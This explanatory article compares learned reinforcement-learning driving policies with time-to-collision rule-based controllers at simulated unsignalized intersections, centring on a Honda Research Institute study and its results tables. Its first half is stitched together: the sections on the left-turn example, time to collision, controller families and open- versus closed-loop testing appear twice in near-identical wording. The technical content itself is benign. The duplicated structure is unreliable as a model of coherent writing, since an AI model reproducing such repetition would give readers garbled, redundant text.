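# Comparing learned driving policies with rule-based controllers at simulated intersections

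## What is compared when a car crosses an intersection in simulation

Researchers test driving software in simulation before using it in a real car, and one standard test is crossing an intersection without a traffic light. The simulator moves several virtual cars, and the software under test drives one of them, called the ego car. The part of the software that decides when the ego car waits, goes or brakes is its controller. Many published tests compare two kinds of controller. A rule-based controller follows rules, formulas or an explicit optimization that engineers wrote and tuned. A learned policy makes decisions using a model trained through simulated trial and error or on human driving. Both drive through the same intersections, often thousands of times, and the researchers report how often each one got across, how often it crashed and how long it took.

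Roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and about half of all traffic injuries happen at intersections each year, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's page *About Intersection Safety*. *Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022) counts 32 points where traffic streams conflict at the crossing of two ordinary two-lane roads, and at 16 of those the paths cross outright. A green arrow removes some of these conflicts by holding the other traffic at a red light. A turn or crossing is unprotected when no signal holds back the conflicting traffic, such as when a car pulls out from a stop sign or turns left on a plain green light while the oncoming cars also have green.

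### An unprotected left turn, second by second

In a country that drives on the right, the ego car waits in the middle of a two-lane main road to turn left into a side street. It has to cross the oncoming lane and then the side street's crosswalk. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, rates this turn as the most demanding of them for safety. According to the catalogue, the turn may start once the signal permits it, the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough and the crosswalk is clear.

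A gap is the time between two successive vehicles passing through the intersection. In this example, the gap between two oncoming cars is 6 seconds, and the ego car sets off half a second after the first has passed. It accelerates at 1.25 metres per second squared, the average that Li and colleagues measured for drivers turning left out of side roads. Its front bumper starts 3.5 m short of the oncoming lane, the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 5 m long, so it must travel 12 m to clear the lane. Its front enters the lane 2.9 seconds into the gap and its tail leaves at 4.9 seconds, 1.1 seconds before the second oncoming car arrives. Traffic engineers call this interval the post-encroachment time, which *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting near-misses at intersections, defines as the time between one road user leaving a conflict point and another arriving there.

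The same turn fails with a 4.5-second gap, because the second car arrives while the rear of the ego car is still in the second car's lane, and one of them has to brake. Even with a 6-second gap, the turn can fail if a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk and the ego car has to stop halfway through.

Human drivers judge gaps in traffic by eye, and traffic engineers summarize this judgement as the critical gap, the shortest gap that a typical driver will accept. Li and colleagues cite the US Highway Capacity Manual, which gives a critical gap of 4.1 seconds for a left turn off a main road and 7.1 seconds for a left turn from a side road onto a two-lane main road, where the driver must clear one stream and join another. Their own observations at T-junctions in Washington state and North Carolina gave 6.2 seconds for left turns from the side road. Road designers allow longer gaps than drivers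 will accept. TxDOT's *Case F-Left turns from the major road*, a section of Texas's road design manual, assumes 5.5 seconds for a passenger car turning off a two-lane road, plus half a second for each additional lane.

A driver who reaches the intersection partway through a gap can use only the rest of it, which engineers call the lag. Li and colleagues found that drivers were less willing to accept a lag than a whole gap of the same length, perhaps because they need a moment to look around after arriving.

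The law also ranks the streams by priority. *Unsignalized Intersections*, a set of teaching notes based on the Highway Capacity Manual, gives the top rank to through traffic on the main road and the second rank to cars turning left off it. A car turning left out of the side road at a four-way intersection has the fourth and lowest rank and yields to everyone. A controller may therefore handle the left turn off the main road well but do badly at the left turn onto it.

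Going too early risks a crash or forces an oncoming driver to brake hard. *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) analysed a US survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Among the intersection crashes attributed to drivers, the critical reason was a misjudged gap or speed in 5.5% and turning with an obstructed view in 7.8%. Both reasons were typical of left turns at traffic signals and stop signs.

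Waiting too long delays the ego car and everyone queuing behind it, and in heavy traffic an overcautious car may not get across at all. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests planners on a left turn across dense oncoming traffic, in which some drivers yield and others do not. One of the older planners deadlocked, and another waited for a car it could have gone ahead of. The new planner had no collisions in 20 runs, but it also deadlocked in one of them (5%).

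### Time to collision

Controllers most commonly measure how close a threat is by time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and course. A car 60 m away that approaches at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) has a TTC of 3 seconds. An ego car stopped outside the oncoming lane is not on a collision course, so a crossing rule assumes that it will make the turn and calculates when the oncoming car would reach the point where their paths cross.

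The weakness of time to collision (TTC) is its assumption that cars keep their present speed. If the driver 60 m away brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car stops after 50 m and never arrives. If the driver speeds up at 2 metres per second squared, it arrives in about 2.6 seconds. The TTC when measured is 3 seconds in both cases. *HERMES* notes that city intersections often violate the assumption because people turn, yield and brake there.

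### The two families of controller

The simplest rule-based controller is a gap rule, under which the car goes when its time to collision (TTC) with every conflicting car exceeds a threshold, and otherwise waits. A state machine splits the manoeuvre into stages such as approach, stop, wait and go, with a written condition for each change of stage. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) reports that state machines were popular in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars.

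A model predictive controller predicts the next few seconds, searches for the sequence of accelerations with the lowest cost (a formula that adds up things like delay, discomfort and closeness to other cars), carries out the first step, and repeats the process. Some authors put optimization-based controllers in a separate family, but in a comparison with learned policies they belong with the rule-based controllers, since engineers choose the cost formula and its weights.

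A planner that uses proposal scoring simulates several candidate trajectories and picks the best. The best-known example is PDM-Closed, from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, scores the 15 resulting trajectories for progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and brakes hard if the best one would crash within 2 seconds.

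Learned policies differ mainly in what they learn from. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in simulation, is rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for crashing, and over many attempts shifts toward behavior that earned more reward. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Hybrids combine learned and hand-written parts. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), for instance, a policy trained with reinforcement learning proposes a speed and a model predictive controller drives the car.

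Rule-based controllers and learned policies each face standard criticisms. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026) points out that every additional car and every additional arm of the intersection multiplies the cases a rule-writer has to foresee. *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) adds that rules which cannot cover everything tend to err toward caution. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, observe that learned planners lack formal safety guarantees and struggle with situations that were rare in their training data. These arguments come mostly from the introductions of papers, where they motivate the work, and the simulated trial should show whether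 they hold at a given intersection.

### Episodes, closed loop and open loop

One simulated run is an episode. The ego car begins at a start position, and the episode ends when the car reaches the goal, collides, or reaches the time limit, which counts as a timeout. In the main experiment of Isele and colleagues, the ego car starts from a standstill, the simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, or 20 seconds. The simulator varies the traffic between episodes, so a controller is tested on many different sequences of gaps.

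These episodes run in closed loop, so the controller's actions change what it encounters next. If the ego car creeps forward, it continues from its new position, and the other cars may respond if the simulator allows it. In an open-loop test, the controller receives a recorded scene, proposes a path, and gets a score for how closely that path matches the human driver's. The recording then continues unchanged, whatever path the controller proposed.

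Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can rank controllers in the wrong order. Dauner and colleagues showed this on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities, with scores from 0 to 100. They trained a small network that received the centre line of the route and the recent motion of the ego car, but no information about other traffic. In open loop, the network scored 86 and the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, scored 38. In closed loop, with the other cars replaying their recorded movements, the formula scored 76 and the network 50.

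The main reason to test in closed loop is that errors build up. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that in closed loop every executed action changes the next observation. A small drift therefore takes the car into positions that no human driver in the recordings reached. An open-loop test resets the car to the human's position each time, so the drift never builds up. Open-loop tests also reveal little about the choice between waiting and going. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, notes that the trade-off between progress and safety cannot appear in open-loop replay, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

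Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better because they check the proposed path for collisions and progress, not only its distance from the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for learned planners that had taken both kinds of test. Across seven planners, distance from the human path had no reliable relation to the closed-loop score. A safety-aware open-loop score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is a small sample, and there were exceptions. SafeDrive had the best open-loop marks for avoiding collisions but came only fifth in closed loop. The paper attributes this to penalties for driving too slowly. That may be right, but two planners with lower open-loop marks for progress finished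 ahead of SafeDrive, so I would treat the explanation as a guess.

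## What is compared when a car crosses an intersection in simulation

Researchers test driving software in simulation before using it in a real car, and one of the standard tests is crossing an intersection without a traffic light. The simulation contains several virtual cars, and the software under test drives one of them, the ego car. The part of the software that decides when the ego car waits, goes or brakes is called the controller. Many published tests compare two kinds of controller. A rule-based controller follows rules, formulas or an explicit optimization that engineers wrote and tuned. A learned policy makes decisions using a model trained by trial and error in simulation or on human driving. Both drive through the same intersections, often thousands of times, and the researchers report how often each one got across, how often it crashed and how long it took.

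Roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and about half of all US traffic injuries each year happen at intersections, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*. *Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022) counts 32 points where traffic streams conflict at the intersection of two ordinary two-lane roads, including 16 where their paths cross outright. A green arrow removes some of these conflicts by holding other traffic at a red light. An unprotected turn or crossing is one made across traffic that no signal holds back, such as pulling out from a stop sign or turning left on a plain green light while oncoming cars also have green.

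### An unprotected left turn, second by second

Suppose the ego car is waiting in the middle of a two-lane main road to turn left into a side street, in a country that drives on the right. It must cross the oncoming lane and then the side street's crosswalk. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, rates this turn as the most demanding for safety. According to the catalogue, the car may start turning once the signal permits it, the gap in the oncoming traffic is long enough and the crosswalk is clear.

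A gap is the time between two successive vehicles passing through the intersection. Suppose two oncoming cars are 6 seconds apart, and the ego car sets off half a second after the first has passed. It accelerates at 1.25 metres per second squared, the average that Li and colleagues measured for drivers turning left out of side roads. Its front bumper starts 3.5 m short of the oncoming lane, the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 5 m long, so it must travel 12 m to clear the lane. Its front enters the lane 2.9 seconds into the gap and its tail leaves at 4.9 seconds, 1.1 seconds before the second oncoming car arrives. Traffic engineers call this margin the post-encroachment time. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting near-misses at intersections, defines it as the interval between one road user leaving a conflict point and another arriving there.

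With a gap of 4.5 seconds the same turn fails, because the second car arrives while the tail of the ego car is still in its lane, and one of them has to brake. Even the 6-second gap can be too short if a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk and forces the ego car to stop halfway through the turn.

Human drivers judge by eye whether a gap in traffic is long enough. Traffic engineers summarize these judgements as the critical gap, the shortest gap that a typical driver will accept. Li and colleagues cite the US Highway Capacity Manual, which gives 4.1 seconds for a left turn off a main road and 7.1 seconds for a left turn from a side road onto a two-lane main road. The side-road turn needs a longer gap because the driver must clear one stream and join another. In their own observations at T-junctions in Washington state and North Carolina, they found a critical gap of 6.2 seconds for left turns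 out of the side road. Road designers allow for longer gaps than the shortest ones drivers accept. TxDOT's *Case F-Left turns from the major road*, a section of Texas's road design manual, uses 5.5 seconds for a passenger car turning off a two-lane road, plus half a second for each further lane.

A driver who reaches the intersection partway through a gap in traffic can use only what remains of it, which engineers call the lag. Li and colleagues found that drivers were less willing to accept a lag than a whole gap of the same length, perhaps because they need a moment to look around after arriving.

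Traffic rules rank the streams of traffic at an intersection by priority. *Unsignalized Intersections*, a set of notes based on the Highway Capacity Manual, gives the top rank to through traffic on the main road and the second rank to cars turning left off it. A car turning left out of the side road at a four-way intersection has the fourth and lowest rank and yields to the other three, so a controller that handles the left turn off the main road well may still do badly at the left turn onto it.

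Going too early risks a crash or forces an oncoming driver to brake hard. *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) analysed a US survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Among the intersection crashes that investigators attributed to drivers, the critical reason was a misjudged gap or speed in 5.5% and a turn with an obstructed view in 7.8%. Both reasons were typical of left turns at traffic signals and stop signs.

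Waiting too long delays the ego car and everyone queuing behind it. In heavy traffic, an overcautious car may not get across at all. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests planners on a left turn across dense oncoming traffic, in which some drivers yield and others do not. One of the comparison planners deadlocked, and another waited for a car it could have gone ahead of. The paper's new planner had no collisions in 20 runs, but it also deadlocked in one of them.

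### Time to collision

Controllers often measure how close a threat is by time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and course. A car 60 m away that approaches at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) is 3 seconds away. If the ego car is stopped outside the oncoming lane, keeping its present speed would not lead to a collision, so a crossing rule assumes that it will make the turn and calculates when the oncoming car would reach the place where the two paths cross.

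TTC can mislead because it assumes that the car keeps its present speed. If the driver 60 m away brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car stops after 50 m and never arrives. If the driver speeds up at 2 metres per second squared, the car arrives in about 2.6 seconds. The TTC at the moment of measurement is 3 seconds in both cases. *HERMES* notes that this assumption often fails at city intersections because cars turn, yield and brake so often there.

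### The two families of controller

The simplest rule-based controller is a gap rule, under which the car goes when its time to collision (TTC) with every conflicting car exceeds a threshold and otherwise waits. A state machine splits the manoeuvre into stages such as approach, stop, wait and go, with a written condition for each change of stage. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) reports that state machines were popular in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars.

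A model predictive controller predicts the next few seconds and searches for the sequence of accelerations with the lowest total penalty for things like delay, discomfort and closeness to other cars. It carries out the first step, then solves the problem again. Some authors treat optimization-based controllers as a separate category, but in a comparison with learned policies they belong with rule-based controllers because engineers choose the penalty formula and its weights.

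A proposal-scoring planner generates several candidate trajectories, simulates each one and picks the best. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents a prominent example, PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, scores the 15 resulting trajectories for progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and brakes hard if even the best one would lead to a crash within 2 seconds.

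Learned policies differ mainly in what they learn from. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in simulation, gains reward for reaching the goal and loses it for crashing, and over many attempts shifts toward behavior that brings more reward. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Hybrids combine learned and hand-written parts. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), for instance, reinforcement learning proposes a speed and a model predictive controller controls the car.

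Rule-based controllers and learned policies each face standard criticisms. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026) points out that each additional car or arm of the intersection multiplies the cases a rule-writer has to foresee. *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) adds that rules that cannot cover every case tend to err toward caution. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) object that learned planners lack formal safety guarantees and may generalize badly from a limited number of examples. These arguments come mostly from paper introductions, where they motivate the work. The simulated trial should settle whether they hold at a given intersection.

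### Episodes, closed loop and open loop

An episode is one simulated run, which begins with the ego car at a start position and ends when the car reaches the goal, collides, or reaches the time limit without doing either (a timeout). In the main experiment of Isele and colleagues, the ego car starts from a standstill, the simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, or 20 seconds. The simulator varies the traffic between episodes, so a controller meets many different sequences of gaps.

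These episodes run in closed loop, so the controller's actions change what it meets next. If the ego car creeps forward, it faces the next second from a new position, and the other cars may respond if the simulator allows it. In an open-loop test, the controller proposes a path for a recorded scene and is scored on how closely that path matches what the human driver did. The recording then continues unchanged, whatever the controller proposed.

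Open-loop tests take little compute and are repeatable, but they can rank controllers in the wrong order. Dauner and colleagues showed this on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities, with scores from 0 to 100. They trained a small network that received the centre line of the route and the recent motion of the ego car, but no information about other traffic. It scored 86 in open loop, while the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, scored 38. In closed loop, with the other cars replaying their recorded movements, the formula scored 76 and the network 50.

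Policies are compared in closed loop mainly because errors build up. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that in closed loop every executed action changes the next observation. A small drift can therefore take the car into positions that no human driver in the recordings reached. An open-loop test keeps the car on the human's recorded positions, so this drift never appears. It also can't measure the choice between waiting and going. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, notes that the trade-off between progress and safety cannot appear in open-loop replay, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

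Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better because they check the proposed path for collisions and progress instead of only measuring its distance from the human's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners that had taken both kinds of test. Distance from the human path had no reliable relation to the closed-loop score across seven planners. A safety-aware open-loop score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but eight is a small sample and there were exceptions. SafeDrive, the planner with the best open-loop marks for avoiding collisions, came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is possible but uncertain, because two planners with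 lower open-loop marks for progress finished ahead of SafeDrive.

### Success rate, collision rate, completion time

Most tables of closed-loop results at intersections start with success rate, collision rate and completion time. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the car reaches the goal, usually without a collision and within the time limit, though the exact criteria vary by benchmark. The collision rate is the share of episodes with a collision. Completion time is the time from start to goal, usually averaged over successful episodes only, which can skew comparisons.

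If every episode ends in a success, a collision or a timeout, a reader can calculate any one share from the other two. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving* reports all three. On its easy setting, pure model predictive control succeeded in 89.4% of episodes, collided in 10.5% and ended some other way in 0.1%. On the moderate setting, the figures were 77.6%, 22.3% and 0.1%. The paper describes this controller as sometimes so cautious that it runs out of time, but nearly all of its failures on these two settings were collisions.

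None of the numbers can be interpreted on its own. The table below shows invented results for four controllers that each drive the same 1,000 episodes with a 20-second limit.

| Controller | Success rate | Collision rate | Timeouts | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0% | 0% | 100% | none |
| Goes at once | 70% | 30% | 0% | 4.5 s |
| Cautious gap rule | 88% | 0% | 12% | 11.0 s |
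| Learned policy | 97% | 1% | 2% | 7.0 s |

The controller that never moves has no collisions, but it never crosses the intersection. The one that goes immediately has the best completion time but crashes in 300 episodes. The learned policy has the highest success rate, but that metric treats a crash and a timeout as equally bad, and most people would not. Compared with the cautious rule, the learned policy has 100 fewer timeouts and 10 more crashes. The choice between them depends on how much worse a crash is than a timeout, which the table does not measure. Someone who thinks a crash is worse than ten timeouts should prefer the rule.

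Karnchanachari and colleagues multiply the rest of nuPlan's closed-loop score by a progress factor that is either 0 or 1, so a car that stands still scores zero.

A controller can also drive cautiously in most runs and still crash in some. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe on an unprotected left turn, running each of 91 test cases three times. In the phase before the paths crossed, 66% of the runs fell in the most cautious of the paper's five classes of behaviour and 10% in the most aggressive. Seven of the 273 runs ended in a collision, and under the paper's rule a single collision fails the manoeuvre.

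## The 2018 study of a learned crossing policy and a time-to-collision rule

In 2017 the Honda Research Institute in California had a test car that crossed intersections using a time-to-collision (TTC) rule. A team there then tried to beat the rule with deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with a neural network as the policy. *Navigating Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Cosgun and colleagues, 2017) reported a first round of simulated trials. The team believed that nobody had tried the method on intersections before. The version published in 2018 adds a second experiment, in which the ego car cannot see all the traffic, so its title includes the word "Occluded".

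The time-to-collision rule was a strong baseline. *Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (Cosgun, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes the test car, a modified Acura RLX that drove itself for 110 km over 44 runs at a test site in Concord, California. The safety driver intervened three times, twice because the car had misjudged its own position and once because a pedestrian's phone had sent the wrong position. The rule caused none of these interventions, but the car turned into cross-traffic in only one of the four staged scenarios.

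### Five intersections and 10,000 trials each

Isele and colleagues built their intersections in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The ego car turns right in the scenario called Right, drives straight across in Forward, turns left in Left, and turns left across two lanes in Left2. In Challenge, it drives straight across six lanes in heavier traffic. The ego car's path is fixed, so the controller decides only when to move and, in one variant, how fast.

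Every lane has a speed limit of 20 m/s. Each controller drove 10,000 trials of each scenario, and every trial used 0.2-second steps and a 20-second time limit.

Each second, SUMO releases a new car with a probability of 0.2 in four scenarios and 0.7 in Challenge. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with random variation in their speeds and some simulated driver error, and they can brake. In a companion paper on the same five scenarios, *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections*, Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura (2017) specify that their 0.2 applies to each lane, which means a car every 5 seconds per lane on average. The main study is less clear about whether its 0.7 applies to each lane or to the whole road.

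The 2017 version also tested a controller that acted at random, which gives a floor for the other results. It got across in 66% of the right turns and crashed in 10%. In Challenge, it got across in 30% and crashed in 41%.

### The time-to-collision rule, step by step

At every time step the rule goes through the same short routine:

1. Draw an imaginary line straight ahead from the front of the ego car.
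2. For each other car, work out how many seconds it needs to reach that line if it keeps its present speed.
3. Take the smallest of these times.
4. If it is above the threshold, go. Otherwise wait, and repeat at the next step.

Once the ego car sets off, it follows the IDM until it reaches the goal, and the rule does not re-evaluate the decision to cross.

Suppose the threshold is 4 seconds and three cars are due to reach the line in 2.5, 5.5 and 6.5 seconds. The smallest time is 2.5, so the ego car waits. When the first car has passed, the other two are 3 and 4 seconds away, and the ego car still waits. It can leave only after 6.5 seconds, when the third car has passed, and only if no new car is then within 4 seconds of the line. The rule applies the same way whichever lane a car is in and whether or not it is braking.

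The rule needs some additions on a real car because the sensors are noisy. Cosgun and colleagues made the test car wait until the TTC had stayed above the threshold for several readings in a row. If a new reading jumped above the last one, the software briefly ignored it and counted down from the earlier value.

The time-to-collision threshold is the only number an engineer has to choose for the rule. Raising it makes crossings safer but lengthens waits. Isele and colleagues set it separately for each scenario, to the lowest value that produced no collisions, so the rule's 0% collision rate in their results is a product of that tuning.

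The 2018 study does not report whether the tuning and the test used the same episodes. If they did, the collision rate of zero was certain before the test began. If the episodes were separate, 10,000 runs per scenario without a collision are real evidence of safety, though the true rate may still be above zero.

In a related study, *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017) tuned nearly the same rule in SUMO. They tried a range of thresholds and chose 4.5 seconds, which gave no collisions in a thousand simulations without making the car too cautious. With that threshold, the car completed every right and left turn in the comparison.

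The rule was tested against a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move. In light traffic the planner barely improved on the rule, averaging 10.65 seconds to cross on right turns compared with 10.73 for the rule. On left turns in light traffic, the planner collided in 0.2% of runs. In denser traffic it was up to 6 seconds faster than the rule. A gap rule with a sensible threshold is hard to improve on when the road is quiet, which is relevant to the results for the four easier scenarios below.

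### The learned policy

Isele and colleagues used a deep Q-network. For each action the car could take, the network estimates how much reward will follow if the car takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed. At first the car acts entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls steadily to 5% over the first half of training.

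They tried several sets of actions:

- **Time-to-go.** The car either waits (for 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps) or goes. After "go" it follows the IDM and cannot change its mind, exactly like the rule.
- **Sequential.** The car accelerates, brakes or holds its speed, again for 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps. It could, for instance, slow down halfway across to let someone pass.
- **Creep-and-go.** The car can wait, edge forward slowly, or go. The 2018 version uses this set for the experiment with hidden traffic.

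The time-to-go network allows the cleaner comparison with the rule because the two differ only in when the car departs, so any difference in the results must come from the departure time.

Both networks in the main experiment receive a bird's-eye grid of the intersection in which every car is visible. The time-to-go network's grid has 18 by 26 cells, and each occupied cell holds the heading and speed of the car there. The sequential network's grid is coarser, at 5 by 11 cells, and adds the TTC to each occupied cell. It covers 20 m ahead and 90 m to each side, and a car at the speed limit travels 90 m in 4.5 seconds. The sequential network has no information about cars outside this area, while the rule considers every car in the scene.

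Crashes become rare once a policy performs reasonably well, and a network learns little from events that are rare in its training data. Isele and colleagues therefore stored collisions in a separate memory and drew half of every training batch from it. They trained each sequential network on a million simulated runs and each time-to-go network on 250,000. Training one network for one scenario took almost a day on a computer with several graphics processors.

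The reward is +1 for getting across, -10 for a collision and -0.01 for every time step, and these values set the trade-off between speed and safety. A second of waiting is five steps and lowers the reward by 0.05, while a crash scores 11 less than a success. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, waiting another second raises the expected reward only if it cuts the chance of a crash by more than 0.05/11, or about 0.45 percentage points. Waiting the full 20 seconds lowers the reward by 1, so a timeout is about a tenth as bad as a crash.

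Results in the companion paper suggest that these numbers may matter a lot. Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura used a time-to-go network of the same design but set the collision penalty to -1, so a crash was penalized about as much as a timeout. Tested on the scenarios they had trained on, their networks crashed in 0.96% of right turns, 3.65% of left turns, 8.15% of the Left2 runs and 21.4% of the Challenge runs. Timeouts almost disappeared. This is roughly what one would expect from a policy trained to treat the two failures alike. They also trained for fewer iterations and kept a much smaller memory of past runs, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. Still, policies labeled "deep Q-network" in results tables can drive very differently.

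### Results with every car in view

The table gives the main results of Isele and colleagues. The timeout rate is 100% minus the success and collision rates. The last column is the average time that other cars spent braking, which the team used to measure how much the ego car disturbed traffic.

| Scenario | Controller | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Completion time | Others braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
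| Right | TTC rule | 99.61% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 6.46 s | 0.31 s |
| Right | Sequential network | 99.50% | 0.47% | 0.03% | 5.47 s | 0.88 s |
| Right | Time-to-go network | 99.96% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 4.63 s | 0.45 s |
| Left | TTC rule | 99.70% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 6.97 s | 0.52 s |
| Left | Sequential network | 99.99% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 5.26 s | 0.38 s |
| Left | Time-to-go network | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 5.24 s | 0.46 s |
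| Left2 | TTC rule | 99.42% | 0.00% | 0.58% | 7.59 s | 0.21 s |
| Left2 | Sequential network | 99.79% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 7.13 s | 0.22 s |
| Left2 | Time-to-go network | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 5.40 s | 0.20 s |
| Forward | TTC rule | 99.91% | 0.00% | 0.09% | 6.19 s | 0.57 s |
| Forward | Sequential network | 99.76% | 0.14% | 0.10% | 4.40 s | 0.61 s |
| Forward | Time-to-go network | 99.78% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 4.63 s | 0.48 s |
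| Challenge | TTC rule | 39.20% | 0.00% | 60.80% | 12.55 s | 1.65 s |
| Challenge | Sequential network | 82.97% | 1.37% | 15.66% | 9.94 s | 1.94 s |
| Challenge | Time-to-go network | 98.46% | 0.84% | 0.70% | 7.94 s | 1.98 s |

In the four easier scenarios, all three controllers got across at least 99.4% of the time. In Forward, the rule had more successes and fewer collisions than the time-to-go network. The clear gain from learning in these four scenarios was speed, with the time-to-go network crossing about a quarter faster than the rule. The network was also faster when the team lowered the rule's threshold until the rule crashed as often as the network did.

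The time-to-go network had 7 collisions in the 40,000 runs of these four scenarios, or about one in 5,700, and 4 of them were on right turns. The count is small enough that repeating the experiment could easily give 3 or 12. Isele and colleagues thought longer training might reduce it to zero, but they did not test this. The sequential network had 72 collisions in the same scenarios.

On right turns, the time-to-go network had 39 fewer timeouts and 4 more crashes per 10,000 runs than the rule, or about ten fewer timeouts for each additional crash. This is close to the ratio at which the network's reward trades timeouts against crashes. For anyone who gives crashes more weight than that, the rule is the better choice on right turns, despite the network's higher success rate.

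The controllers' results diverge on Challenge. The rule never crashed, but it got across in only 39.2% of runs, not far above the random controller's 30%. The time-to-go network got across in 98.46% of runs and crashed in 0.84%. Over 10,000 runs, the network had 6,010 fewer timeouts than the rule and 84 more crashes, or about 72 fewer timeouts for each additional crash.

This trade-off is much better than the one on the right turn, but the 20-second limit makes the network look better than it should. A human driver who takes half a minute to cross a busy six-lane road has not failed. The rule's completion time of 12.55 seconds also makes it look faster than it was, because that figure leaves out the 60.8% of runs in which the car was still waiting.

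Isele and colleagues call the braking times comparable and found no conclusive evidence that the networks were more aggressive than the rule. This seems fair for the time-to-go network overall. On right turns, however, the sequential network made other cars brake nearly three times as long as the rule did. Right turns were also its worst scenario for collisions apart from Challenge.

They also concluded that choosing the moment of departure matters most, because the simpler time-to-go network succeeded at least as often as the sequential one in all five scenarios. Their results fit this, but the two networks also differed in architecture, view of the traffic and number of training runs. The sequential network's 4.5-second horizon may have hurt it in the Challenge scenario, where the crossing is longest.

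Each network in the table was tested on the scenario it had trained on. The networks usually did worse on other scenarios, and a network trained on Left2 hardly ever moved on the single-lane roads.

### Why the rule waits too long

Isele and colleagues watched runs of both controllers and traced the rule's delays to its use of a single threshold for all lanes. The threshold has to be long enough for the ego car to reach the farthest lane, which makes it much longer than necessary for cars in the nearest lane.

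A rough calculation assumes a 5 m ego car crossing six lanes, each 3.5 m wide, from a standstill at the edge of the first lane, with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Its tail clears the nearest lane after 2.9 seconds and the farthest after 5.1 seconds. Protecting the far lane without relying on anyone to brake therefore takes a threshold of about 5 seconds, nearly twice what the near lane needs.

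The rule also waits for cars that will be gone in time. In the same example, the front of the ego car enters the farthest lane after 4.2 seconds. A car in that lane that will pass in 1.5 seconds is no threat, but its TTC of 1.5 seconds keeps the ego car at the line. According to Isele and colleagues, the time-to-go network often set off while other cars were still in the intersection or approaching it, correctly anticipating that they would clear, while the rule often waited until the road was empty.

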